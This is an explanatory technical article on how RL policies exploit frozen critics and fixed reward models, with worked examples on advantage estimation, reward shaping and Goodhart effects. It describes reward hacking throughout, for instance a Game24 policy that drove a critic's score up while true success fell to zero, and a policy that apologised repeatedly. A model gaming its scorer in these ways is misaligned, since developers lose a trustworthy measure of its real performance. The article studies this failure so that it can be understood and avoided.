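# How policies exploit a frozen learned critic during reinforcement learning

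## Policies, critics and what it means to freeze one

Reinforcement learning trains a model, called the policy, by having it act, scoring the results and making the better-scoring actions more likely. Many methods pair the policy with a critic, a second learned model that estimates how much reward to expect from a given point onwards, so that training can credit the individual choices that helped. The critic normally keeps learning alongside the policy, but a frozen critic's parameters stay fixed while the policy changes. If a frozen critic overrates some kind of output, it will keep doing so however often the policy produces that output.

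Li, Li and colleagues recount in *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) that developers of reasoning models had largely dropped the critic because it took a lot of computing resources and its estimates seemed unreliable. Their method brings back the critic but keeps it frozen, and a few other groups have tried frozen critics since 2025.

### One training step

In *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) divide the training loop for language models into generation, assessment and training stages.

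During generation, the policy samples outputs. Suppose the prompt asks for 17 × 24 and one output is "17 × 20 + 17 × 4 = 340 + 68 = 408". A language model produces this one token at a time, where a token is a word, a number or part of one. The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action $a_t$ is the next token, and the next state is $s_t$ with that token added.

In the assessment stage, the output receives a reward. For arithmetic, the reward can come from a verifier, a program that compares the final number with the known answer, here 408, and returns 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Every earlier token receives a reward of zero. The critic produces an estimate at each position in the same output. The software uses the reward and these estimates to compute an advantage for each token, which is positive if the token did better than the policy's average and negative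 if it did worse. In the training stage, the software adjusts the policy's parameters to make tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The updated policy then generates the next batch.

The return from step $t$ is the sum of the rewards still to come:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. Training language models on human preferences usually uses $\gamma = 1$, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). With $\gamma = 1$ and a single reward at the end of a solution, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the return at every token equals that reward.

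Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, give the standard definitions of state value, action value and advantage for a policy $\pi$:

$$V^\pi(s_t) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t], \qquad Q^\pi(s_t,a_t) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t,a_t]$$

The advantage of a token is its action value minus the value of the state in which the policy chose it, or $A^\pi = Q^\pi - V^\pi$.

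When the reward is 1 or 0, state value is the probability that the policy will reach the right answer from that state. Suppose the policy has written "340 +". Five times in six it continues with "68", and then finishes correctly 95% of the time. One time in six it writes "58", and then recovers only 5% of the time. The state value at "340 +" is the weighted average of the two, 0.80. The token "68" has an action value of 0.95 and so an advantage of +0.15, while "58" has an advantage of −0.75. The superscript $\pi$ shows that value depends on the policy as well as the state. A policy that was better at addition would have a higher value at the same half-finished sum.

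Nobody can compute these expectations exactly, so the critic $V_\phi$ supplies estimates. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard algorithm that trains a critic beside the policy, each new batch of outputs also serves to refit the critic, by shrinking the squared gap between its estimates and return targets computed from that batch. One way to estimate an advantage is to take the observed final reward and subtract $V_\phi(s_t)$. Another looks a single step ahead:

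$$\hat{A}_t = r_t + \gamma V_\phi(s_{t+1}) - V_\phi(s_t)$$

This second formula bootstraps, meaning that it uses the critic's estimate of a later state in place of the eventual outcome. Schulman and colleagues' estimator blends the two approaches through a parameter $\lambda$, which ranges from 0 (only the one-step formula) to 1 (the whole observed outcome).

Many set-ups also keep a reference policy, a copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning began. It makes it possible to measure how far training has moved the policy, through the KL divergence:

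$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is a whole output. Natural logarithms give the divergence in nats. At a divergence of 3 nats, a typical output from the policy is about 20 times ($e^3$) more likely under the policy than under the reference. Researchers often subtract a multiple of the divergence from the reward during training to keep the policy close to the reference.

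### Four kinds of scorer

A critic is easy to confuse with the other scorers in a training pipeline, partly because most of them are language models with a small extra layer that outputs a number.

| Scorer | What it scores | What it reports | Where its numbers come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | A finished output | Right or wrong | A rule or a known answer |
| Reward model | A finished output | One score for the whole | Usually human preferences between pairs of outputs |
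| Process reward model | Each step of an output | One score per step | Labels on individual steps |
| Critic | An unfinished output | The return to expect from there | Returns of outputs that some policy wrote |

A process reward model and a critic both score a partial output, but the process reward model judges the latest step, while the critic estimates the eventual reward. If the policy opens with "17 × 24 = 24 × 17", a process reward model should score the step well because it is correct, but the critic's estimate should barely move because the step brings the answer no closer. In practice, the two models can estimate nearly the same thing. Some developers label a step by having a model complete the solution from that point many times and counting the successes. A process reward model trained on such labels estimates something very close to a state value, which is what the critic estimates.

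Reward models can also act as critics. An ordinary reward model is trained only on its score at the last token, and its scores at earlier tokens are mostly noise. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, tested this by using such models to pick the better of two responses from only the first half of each. Most were right about half the time, which is chance. Nikulkov then added terms to the training loss that push the score at every token towards the expected final score, and accuracy on half-responses rose to as much as 88.9%. In one demonstration, the prompt is to list the first ten Fibonacci numbers, and the response has 10 where 8 should be. The retrained model's score drops sharply at the wrong number and partly recovers as correct ones follow. A good critic should behave this way, and Nikulkov goes on to use one model as both reward model and critic.

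### What exactly stays fixed

The word "frozen" covers three different arrangements, and evidence about one does not automatically carry over to another.

In the simplest case, engineers deliberately hold the critic fixed while the policy trains. Li and colleagues take a critic from an earlier PPO run with verifier-supplied rewards and stop updating it. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain Value, Not Reward*, fit a critic to scored responses and freeze it before the policy starts to learn. In Nikulkov's leanest variant, a single frozen network serves as both the critic and the reward model.

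The usual arrangement in training on human preferences is a fixed reward model beside a critic that still learns. Besta and colleagues give the reasoning behind this split. A fixed reward model gives the policy a stationary objective, whereas the critic has to estimate what the current policy will achieve and must therefore follow it. It is tempting to conclude that the refitted critic keeps the whole system honest, but the critic's only source of truth here is the reward model. Write $R$ for the true reward and $\hat{R}$ for the reward model's score. With no discounting and no other reward, the best possible fit is

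$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat{R} \mid s_t] = \mathbb{E}_\pi[R \mid s_t] + \mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat{R} - R \mid s_t]$$

The first term on the right is the true value. The second is the reward model's average error on the outputs the current policy would go on to produce. Refitting updates the critic to match the current policy but doesn't correct this error. If the reward model adds 0.2 to any solution ending in "I have double-checked this", a perfectly refitted critic will predict the extra 0.2 as soon as the policy starts heading for that phrase.

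Huang and colleagues go further, arguing that if no new rewards arrive during training, learning a critic from a fixed reward model adds no information, so one might as well fit the critic once and freeze it. It is hard to dispute that this learning adds no information about the true reward. But freezing the critic also requires it to stay accurate as the policy changes, which their formal result assumes by bounding the critic's error. They also argue that rewards in open-ended tasks hardly depend on which policy wrote the answer. This holds for finished answers, but Nikulkov notes that the expected reward of an unfinished answer depends on which policy completes it. Huang and colleagues partly account for this by giving their critic sample outputs from the policy to indicate how it behaves.

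In the last arrangement, offline reinforcement learning, the critic learns only from a fixed dataset, such as an archive of marked solutions. Its parameters may change throughout training, but it receives no data on what happens when the policy tries something outside that dataset. Huang and colleagues' critic is both offline and frozen.

### Exploitation and its visible sign

A rising learned score during training is, on its own, weak evidence that the policy is improving. The sign of exploitation is a learned score that rises while the true reward stalls or falls. Detecting it therefore requires a second measurement, from a verifier or a stronger judge, that is not part of the training signal.

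*Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) reports an extreme case of a policy exploiting a frozen critic. The task was Game24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, and the critic was frozen after pretraining. The policy improved at first. Then, between iterations 250 and 1,500, the critic's value on the training batch rose from about 3 logits to over 80, while the true success rate on the same batch fell from 78% to zero. Logits express probability on a log-odds scale, so the critic's estimated probability of success rose from about 95% to nearly 100%.

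### Why freeze a critic, and why it invites trouble

Freezing the critic saves the memory and computation needed to update it, which matters because a trainable critic is often as large as the policy. A critic that already predicts success can also replace the reward, so that training needs no reference answers or human labels once the critic exists. Huang and colleagues also cite stability as an advantage, since the policy no longer learns from estimates that shift during training. A critic trained beforehand can also give useful estimates from the start. In Nikulkov's experiments, a conventional critic took 20 to 30 steps to become accurate, and its poor signals could harm the policy in the meantime.

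The problem is distribution shift, a mismatch between the data a model was trained on and the data it later scores. A critic learns from outputs that an earlier policy wrote. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) prove in *BRACE* that exact regression on outputs from an old policy $\mu$ teaches the critic $V^\mu$, the old policy's value, but the update needs $V^\pi$, the current policy's value. This happens because the critic is trained to predict the final reward, so its best fit is the average reward over the continuations in the data, which $\mu$ wrote. The resulting error, $V^\pi(s_t) - V^\mu(s_t)$, was largest near the start of a response, when most of the text was still unwritten. Zhao and colleagues study systems in which the critic's data lags the policy by a limited number of updates, whereas with a frozen critic the lag grows at every step.

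A frozen critic can be out of date without being exploited. Suppose the policy learns to add reliably and now succeeds 99% of the time from "340 +", while the critic's estimate is still 0.80. This estimate is too low, so it does not draw the policy towards bad answers. The more dangerous errors are on outputs that the old policy almost never produced, such as a solution that breaks off mid-line or repeats itself for pages. No data constrained the critic's estimates for these outputs, so they could be far too high, and training will push the policy towards any overestimated output it happens to produce.

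Fixed reward models have the same weakness. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, even with unlimited comparisons from the starting policy, the reward model that best fits that policy's outputs is generally not the one that best fits a later policy's outputs. Their argument assumes that no setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces human judgement exactly, which seems safe.

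Only experiments can show how quickly the mismatch does harm, and some frozen critics still perform well. Nikulkov's frozen critic matched a conventional set-up on validation scores, although those scores came from a reward model. The comparison that used a separate language model as judge tested a different variant, in which a small add-on to the critic kept learning.

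## Which uses of a critic let its errors be exploited

Whether a frozen critic's errors do harm depends partly on how the training algorithm uses the critic's estimates. The algorithm can subtract them from the observed return as a baseline, bootstrap from them to compute advantages, use them as the policy's reward, or differentiate through the critic to determine how to change the policy's actions.

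The same example illustrates all four uses. Suppose the policy has a 60% chance of solving a problem, and at any point it can write the line "Let me check that", which doesn't change the chance. After a check line, the critic estimates 0.8, which is 0.2 too high, but it is right about every other state. The policy writes the line ten times in a row, then finishes the solution. For simplicity, each line counts as one action and there is no discounting.

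Writing another check line is exactly as good as moving on, so a sound update would favour neither. The table shows how much extra credit the critic's error gives a check line compared with moving on.

| Use of the critic | Undeserved credit for the first check line | Undeserved credit summed over all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline subtracted from the observed return | 0 | 0 |
| Bootstrapped advantage, $\lambda = 0.95$ | 0.08 | 0.48 |
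| Bootstrapped advantage, $\lambda = 0$ | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Reward: the score, paid after every line | 2.0 | 11.0 |
| Reward: the score, paid once at the end | 0 | 0 |
| Reward: the change in score, paid after every line | 0 | 0 |
| Source of gradients | A slope of 0.2 | Slopes adding up to 2.0 |

### Subtracting the critic from the observed return

Policy gradient methods move the policy's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

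$$g = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \hat{A}_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

The gradient of the log-probability is the direction that makes the token $a_t$ more likely, and the advantage estimate $\hat{A}_t$ scales it. In the baseline use, $\hat{A}_t = G_t - b(s_t)$, where $b(s_t)$ is the critic's estimate before the policy chose the token. The baseline's contribution to the expected update at a state $s$ is

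$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\left[b(s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right] = b(s)\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)} = b(s)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The action probabilities always add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero, and the baseline $b$ drops out whatever its value. The proof requires only that $b$ does not depend on the action. Schulman and colleagues prove a slightly more general version, in which the baseline can depend on anything that happened before the action.

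For example, the policy continues the half-finished sum "340 +" with "68" five times in six and "58" one time in six. Sampling "68" contributes 1/6 per unit of advantage to the gradient for the "68" logit (the token's score before the model converts scores to probabilities), and sampling "58" contributes −5/6. A baseline that is 0.2 too high lowers both advantages by 0.2. The effects of this error cancel on average because the smaller change is five times as frequent as the larger one: 5/6 × 1/6 − 1/6 × 5/6 = 0.

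A bad baseline makes the updates noisier. After a check line, the return is 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. The mean squared advantage is 0.24 with the correct baseline of 0.6 and 0.28 with the critic's 0.8. Larger batches can average out this extra noise. Schulman and colleagues point out that bias is a more serious problem because it can lead training to a poor policy even with unlimited samples. A stale critic used only as a baseline adds variance but no bias, provided that the return itself comes from a trustworthy source such as a verifier.

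The baseline must not depend on the action, and refitting the critic can break this condition in a way that a frozen critic can't. If the algorithm refits the critic on a batch and then uses the new estimates as baselines for the same batch, the baselines depend on the actions in it. In the extreme case, the critic fits the batch so closely that every one-step advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing. Schulman and colleagues avoid this by updating the policy before the critic. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) train a 122-billion-parameter model to work in a computer terminal. They update the critic first, but compute advantages from the estimates it gave before the update.

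### Bootstrapping from later estimates

The observed return is noisy because it depends on everything the policy does afterwards. A $k$-step advantage estimate reduces the noise by adding up only the next $k$ rewards and letting the critic estimate the rest:

$$\hat{A}_t^{(k)} = \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \gamma^j r_{t+j} + \gamma^k V_\phi(s_{t+k}) - V_\phi(s_t)$$

Generalised advantage estimation, the method of Schulman and colleagues, averages these estimates over every $k$, with weights that shrink by a factor of $\lambda$ each time. The average simplifies to a sum of one-step terms:

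$$\hat{A}_t = (1-\lambda)\sum_{k \ge 1} \lambda^{k-1} \hat{A}_t^{(k)} = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l \delta_{t+l}$$

Here $\delta_t$ is the one-step estimate, $\hat{A}_t^{(1)}$.

To see how the critic's errors enter, write its estimate as the true value plus an error, $V_\phi(s) = V^\pi(s) + e(s)$, with no error once the output has ended. With $\gamma = 1$, the errors contribute

$$-e(s_t) + (1-\lambda)\sum_{m \ge 1} \lambda^{m-1} e(s_{t+m})$$

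to the advantage. The term $-e(s_t)$ is a baseline error, which the proof above shows to be harmless on average. The sum is the harmful part, because it covers the states that the chosen action leads to and so depends on the action. An action gains credit whenever it leads to states that the critic overrates. At $\lambda = 1$ the factor in front is zero and the harmful part vanishes, however wrong the critic is. At $\lambda = 0$ the action receives the whole error of the next state.

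In the example with $\lambda = 0$, the advantage estimates are +0.2 for the first check line, 0 for each of the next nine and −0.2 for moving on. The error affects the policy even though these estimates sum to zero, because the update depends on the relative advantages of the options at each state. After each of the ten check lines, another check has an advantage of 0 and moving on has −0.2, so the update favours checking again by 0.2. If the policy keeps checking until it reaches the length limit, the solution fails, but only the last line before the limit receives the penalty. Refitting the critic on verified outcomes would gradually lower the 0.8 estimate and let the failure affect the advantages of earlier lines, whereas a frozen critic keeps estimating 0.8.

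With $\lambda = 0.95$, the error gives the first check line extra credit of $0.2 \times (1 - 0.95^{10}) = 0.08$. The last check line gets 0.01 because only one overrated state follows it. The ten check lines together get 0.48.

When Schulman and colleagues trained simulated robots to walk and balance, the best values of $\lambda$ were mostly between 0.92 and 0.99, and the one-step estimate ($\lambda = 0$) was too biased to work well. But they refitted their critic after every batch, so its errors had little time to grow. A frozen critic and long outputs are both reasons to choose a higher $\lambda$. Even at $\lambda = 0.95$, the outcome of a solution has a weight of about 0.6% in the advantage of a token 100 positions before the end, so nearly all of that advantage comes from the critic.

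Exploitable errors in a critic are hard to find because measuring $e(s)$ at even one state takes many sampled completions. *TPPO* (2026), which trains critics for reasoning tasks, measures the error only at selected points in a response and notes that this can miss fluctuations between them. An error confined to one kind of line, as in the example, could easily fall between those points.

### Paying the policy the critic's score

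A policy can exploit a critic's errors most directly when the critic's score is the reward. If the algorithm gives this reward after every line, the ten check lines receive 8.0 in total. The critic's error accounts for 2.0 of that, and the first line gets all 2.0 as undeserved credit because its return includes every later reward. The policy would receive the other 6.0 even if the critic were perfectly accurate, because each useless line would still receive 0.6. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) similarly notes that, in reward functions written by language models, repeated per-step bonuses can favour longer trajectories or delay the end of the task.

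Giving the critic's score as a reward only once, at the end, removes the incentive to pile up lines. Li and colleagues' method, which uses one frozen critic as both reward and baseline, works this way. In the example, the ten checks add no reward because the solution ends with an ordinary line. If it ended with a check line, the policy would gain 0.2, whether it had written one check or ten. But each repetition makes the text longer, and the critic may not have been trained on text like it. If the critic's estimate rose by 0.2 with every repetition, ending on the tenth would add 2.0.

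Another option keeps a payment at every step but pays only the change in score. This is potential-based shaping, which adds a term to the true reward:

$$\tilde{r}_t = r_t + \gamma \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

Potential-based shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward, where the potential $\Phi$ can be any function of the state, including a critic's estimate. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999) that this addition leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Apart from rescaling the reward, any other kind of change can make a worse policy optimal unless one assumes more about the environment.

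With the critic as $\Phi$, the first check line earns +0.2, the next nine earn nothing and moving on costs 0.2. The payments cancel over the whole solution for any potential, because each state's potential enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Over an episode of $N$ steps, only the two ends survive:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t\left(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right) = \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

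The final potential $\Phi(s_N)$ can influence the policy, but the starting potential $\Phi(s_0)$ cannot, because it is fixed before the policy acts. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible endings, one with a true reward of 100 and a potential of 10, the other with no true reward and a potential of 1,000. With shaping, the second ending has the higher return for any discount factor above about 0.1. Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, including at a time limit, fixes this. Cancelling the final shaping reward instead does not work, since the states just before the end can have similarly unequal potentials.

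The guarantee therefore holds only if the true reward remains in place, the potential depends only on the state, the shaping term uses the same discount factor as the return, and the potential is zero at the end. Under these conditions, even a badly wrong potential does limited harm. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that in Q-learning, a method that keeps an estimate of the value of each action, shaping leads to the same updates as adding the potential to the initial estimates. An error in the potential thus works like a bad first guess, which experience can correct. However, a learner that starts with estimates that are too low may take exponentially long to find the goal.

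Shaping also explains why bootstrapping lets a policy gain from the critic's errors. Schulman and colleagues observe that with the critic as the potential, the shaped reward is exactly $\delta_t$, the one-step term in their estimator, generalised advantage estimation. The estimator adds up these shaped rewards but shrinks later ones by a factor of $\lambda$ per step. In the example, the first check line receives 0.2 immediately, and the matching −0.2 arrives ten lines later. At $\lambda = 0.95$, that penalty has shrunk to 0.12, so the policy gains 0.08 overall.

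Recent methods for language models use potential-based shaping but don't always keep its guarantee. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) uses a learned score for reasoning quality as the potential. The prompt scores zero, so the bonuses add up to the learned score of the finished response. Grześ's counterexample relies on the same kind of non-zero final potential. Padding in the middle of the response earns nothing, but the policy can still gain from finished responses that the scorer overrates.

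*Tev* (2026) gives up the guarantee to reward partial progress on long tasks that the policy rarely completes. To limit the damage, it sets the potential to 1 exactly when a verifier passes the result, and it scores every passing attempt above every failing one. Errors in the potential can then change the ranking only among failed attempts. However, a policy that never succeeds could still learn to produce failures that the potential overrates.

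Changing the discount in the shaping term also breaks the exact cancellation, but it can discourage padding. If the shaping term uses a discount of 0.95 while the return uses none, each repeated check line receives a shaping reward of 0.95 × 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.04. *SHAPE* (2026) uses a discount that depends on length and reports better results with far fewer tokens.

### Differentiating through the critic

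In the other three uses, the algorithm sees only the critic's number for a state that the policy actually reached. When actions are continuous, such as the torque on a robot's joint, it can also ask how that number would change if the action were slightly different. Silver, Lever and colleagues (2014), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithms*, proved that for a policy that always picks the action $\mu_\theta(s)$ in state $s$, the gradient of expected return is

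$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_s\left[\nabla_\theta \mu_\theta(s)\; \nabla_a Q^\mu(s,a)\big|_{a=\mu_\theta(s)}\right]$$

The second factor is the slope of the action value, which gives the direction in which to change the action. The first factor converts that direction into a change in the policy's parameters. Since the true $Q^\mu$ is unknown, the algorithm uses the critic's slope instead. Silver and colleagues warn that the resulting update may not follow the true gradient, or even point in a direction that improves the policy.

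For this use, suppose the policy in the example chooses a number $x$, where 0 means moving on and 1 means writing a full check line. The true value is 0.6 for every $x$, but the critic estimates $0.6 + 0.2x$. Its slope is 0.2 instead of zero, so each of the ten decisions moves towards checking. Unless the policy's design limits $x$, it can also rise past 1, and at $x = 5$ the critic would estimate a 160% chance of success. The Game24 policy that exploited its frozen critic learned from this kind of update, which follows the critic's slope.

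A critic's value estimates can also be accurate while their slopes are badly wrong. Suppose the error at action $a$ is $0.01 \sin(100a)$. It never exceeds 0.01 in size, which would pass most tests of accuracy, but its slope reaches 1. Training a critic to predict returns penalises errors in value but doesn't directly penalise errors in slope.

Silver and colleagues describe a class of critics that avoids this bias. These critics are linear in the action's distance from the policy's current choice, and their slopes must match the true slopes as closely as possible. But such a critic is accurate only near the current policy, and its estimates go to plus or minus infinity for large actions. Freezing it while the policy moves away would therefore remove the conditions that made it safe.

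Heess, Wayne and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Continuous Control Policies by Stochastic Value Gradients*, extended the approach to stochastic policies. They write each action as a deterministic function of the state and random noise, so the algorithm can differentiate through the function with the noise held fixed. Their methods differ in how much they rely on the critic. SVG(0) uses only the critic's slope with respect to the action. SVG(1) differentiates through one step of a learned model of the environment and uses the critic's slope at the next state. SVG(∞) carries gradients back along the whole observed trajectory and needs no critic, but errors in the learned model can build up. SVG(1) performed well in all their experiments, but its critic kept learning from new data throughout.

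Differentiating through a critic changes how a policy finds the critic's errors. With sampled updates, the policy has to produce an overrated action by chance before training can reinforce it. With differentiated updates, the critic's slope points towards higher estimates even if the policy has never tried the actions that receive them. Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026) compare the two kinds of estimator in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*. The sampled kind uses only the score, not the local shape of the function, so it has higher variance. The differentiated kind usually has lower variance but needs a smooth path from the parameters to the score. In an ordinary language model, choosing a discrete token breaks that path, which is why most language-model training relies on sampled updates. Language models that work with continuous quantities restore the path, which exposes the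 policy to the critic's slope again.

### What normalisation and clipping change

The proofs above assume plain policy gradient updates, but most language-model training also rescales the advantages and limits the size of each update.

Li and colleagues, for instance, normalise their advantages, which usually means subtracting the batch average and dividing by the standard deviation. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular method without a critic, does something similar with the rewards of several responses to the same prompt. As Asadulaev and colleagues write it, the advantage of response $i$ is

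$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r) + \xi}$$

where $\xi$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The mean includes the response's own reward, so strictly it is not independent of the action. This turns out to be harmless. With $n$ responses, subtracting the full mean is the same as subtracting the mean of the others and multiplying by $(n-1)/n$. For eight responses, the numerator is 7/8 as large and points the same way.

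Dividing by the standard deviation matters more when the reward is a learned score. If two responses have the same true quality, but the critic scores one 0.6 and the other 0.8 because the second ends with a check line, normalisation turns the scores into −1 and +1. A wrong and a right answer, with rewards of 0 and 1, also become −1 and +1, so the critic's error of 0.2 has as much influence as the difference between failure and success. A gap of 0.01 would have nearly the same effect. Even small errors in a learned reward can therefore do harm, particularly on prompts where the responses hardly differ in quality.

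Clipping is PPO's way of limiting updates. The algorithm computes the ratio $\rho$ between a token's probability under the current policy and its probability under the policy that generated it, and maximises

$$\min\left(\rho \hat{A},\; \text{clip}(\rho, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}\right)$$

Clipping removes a token's contribution to the gradient once its probability has moved far enough in the direction its advantage favours. This can disrupt the cancellation that makes a baseline harmless. Suppose clipping has removed the contribution of "58" in the sum "340 +", because its probability has already fallen by more than the limit. The baseline error of 0.2 still affects the gradient when the policy samples "68", but "58" no longer offsets it. This leaves a slight push against the correct token, of about 0.03 in the units used earlier.

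Clipping has this effect only when the policy has moved since it generated the batch. Li and colleagues take a single gradient step per batch, so the ratio is still 1 when they compute the gradient and clipping removes nothing. Yang and colleagues generate each batch while the previous update is still running, so their data lag the policy by one update and clipping can let some of the critic's baseline error affect the update.

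## How optimisation pressure turns a scorer's errors into lost reward

When a learned score serves as the reward, training favours the outputs that score highest, and some of them score highly only because the scorer overrates them. Suppose a policy writes ten equally good solutions, and a scorer rates each one with an independent, normally distributed error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The scorer has no bias, but it overrates the highest-scoring solution by 1.54 on average, because that solution is the one with the largest error. With 1,000 solutions, the average overrating rises to 3.24.

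Most measurements of this effect come from fixed reward models, which researchers have used for longer than frozen critics. The same argument applies to a frozen critic whose score is the reward.

### Errors that only waste effort

Solutions usually differ in quality as well, so selecting for a high score raises both true reward and error. In the simplest case, an output's true value $V$ and the scorer's error $X$ are independent and normally distributed across the reference policy's outputs, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The learned score $U = V + X$ then has variance 2.

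For any given KL divergence, the policy with the highest average score is a tilted version of the reference policy:

$$\pi_\eta(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{\eta U(y)}$$

The optimal policy under a KL penalty reweights the starting policy's outputs in proportion to $e^{\eta \times \text{score}}$, where a weaker penalty means a larger $\eta$. Suppose the score is the sum of true value and an independent error, both normal with variance 1. The reweighting then raises the average score by $2\eta$ at a KL divergence of $\eta^2$ nats from the starting policy. At 8 nats, $\eta$ is 2.83 and the score has risen by 5.66, but half of that rise is error, so true value has risen by only 2.83. A perfect scorer would have raised true value by 4 at the same divergence. Picking the best of 8,192 samples also gives a divergence of about 8 nats, and raises the score by about 5.4 and true value by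 about 2.7.

The gain splits evenly because $V$ and $X$ have the same variance. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove the general rule, which for averages of zero is

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = u\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

If the error had three times the variance of the true value, only a quarter of the gain in score would be real. This effect is called regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

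Regressional Goodhart makes the learned score rise more than true reward, but it never makes true reward fall. At 32 nats of KL divergence in the example, the score has risen by 11.3 and true value by 5.66. The tilt $e^{\eta(V+X)}$ is the product of $e^{\eta V}$ and $e^{\eta X}$. Since $V$ and $X$ are independent, the first factor raises true value exactly as a perfect scorer would at the same $\eta$. The second factor only selects for larger errors, which accounts for 4 nats of the divergence when the example's total is 8.

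### Errors that make true reward fall

As $\eta$ increases, true reward changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\eta}\,\mathbb{E}_\eta[V] = \mathrm{Cov}_\eta(V, U) = \mathrm{Var}_\eta(V) + \mathrm{Cov}_\eta(V, X)$$

where the variance and covariances are over the outputs that the tilted policy currently produces. True reward falls when higher-scoring outputs are, on average, worse ones. For that to happen, the scorer's errors must be larger on worse outputs, by enough to outweigh the first term.

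A small example shows how optimisation can turn a scorer's errors into lost reward late in training, even if its scores are almost always right at the start. Suppose the reference policy answers an arithmetic problem correctly 60% of the time and wrongly almost 40% of the time. Once in 10,000 attempts, it writes a solution that breaks off mid-line. The scorer gives correct answers 1 and wrong answers 0, but it gives broken-off solutions 2 because its training data contained none. Their true reward is 0. The table shows what happens as the policy shifts towards higher-scoring solutions.

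| $\eta$ | KL divergence (nats) | Learned score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 7 | 1.4 | 1.15 | 0.85 |
| 9 | 4.8 | 1.57 | 0.43 |
| 12 | 8.7 | 1.96 | 0.04 |

At first, the tilt replaces wrong answers with correct ones, which the scorer rightly scores higher. Once few wrong answers remain, the main difference left in score is between correct answers and broken-off ones, and the scorer wrongly scores the broken-off ones higher. An ordinary accuracy test would probably miss this error, because the scorer is correct on 99.99% of the reference policy's outputs, and a sample of 5,000 would more likely than not contain no broken-off solution.

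The early improvement in true reward depends on the scorer's worst errors being on rare outputs. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses a similarly small model to compare two scorers whose largest error is the same size, 0.9. One overrates rare, poor outputs, and with it true reward rose from 0.31 to about 0.67, then fell to 0.40 as the tilt grew stronger. The other makes its largest error on an output the policy already produces often, and true reward fell from the start.

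Gao and colleagues expect errors away from the training data to be the main reason true reward falls in practice. Their example is a reward model that learns from data in which longer answers are always better, and so keeps rewarding length after it has stopped helping. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies, which led the policy to keep apologising until training collapsed.

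Heavy-tailed errors can also cancel the gains. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows. Suppose that probability is $1/t^2$ under the reference policy. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a million outputs and average 2,000. A policy that produces such outputs 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the reference policy, raises the average score by about 20 with a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats. A policy that produces errors above a million once in 100,000 outputs raises it by the same amount with a divergence of 0.00015 nats. With the normally distributed score, a gain of 20 would require 100 nats. True reward barely changes in the heavy-tailed case, because nearly all outputs are the same as before.

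In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that for any heavy-tailed score, a policy with a tiny KL divergence can reach an arbitrarily high average score with no improvement in true reward. They also consider selecting outputs that score above a threshold. If the error is independent of true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, true reward among the selected outputs returns to its starting level as the threshold rises. If error and true reward are independent and light-tailed, and true reward has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises true reward without limit.

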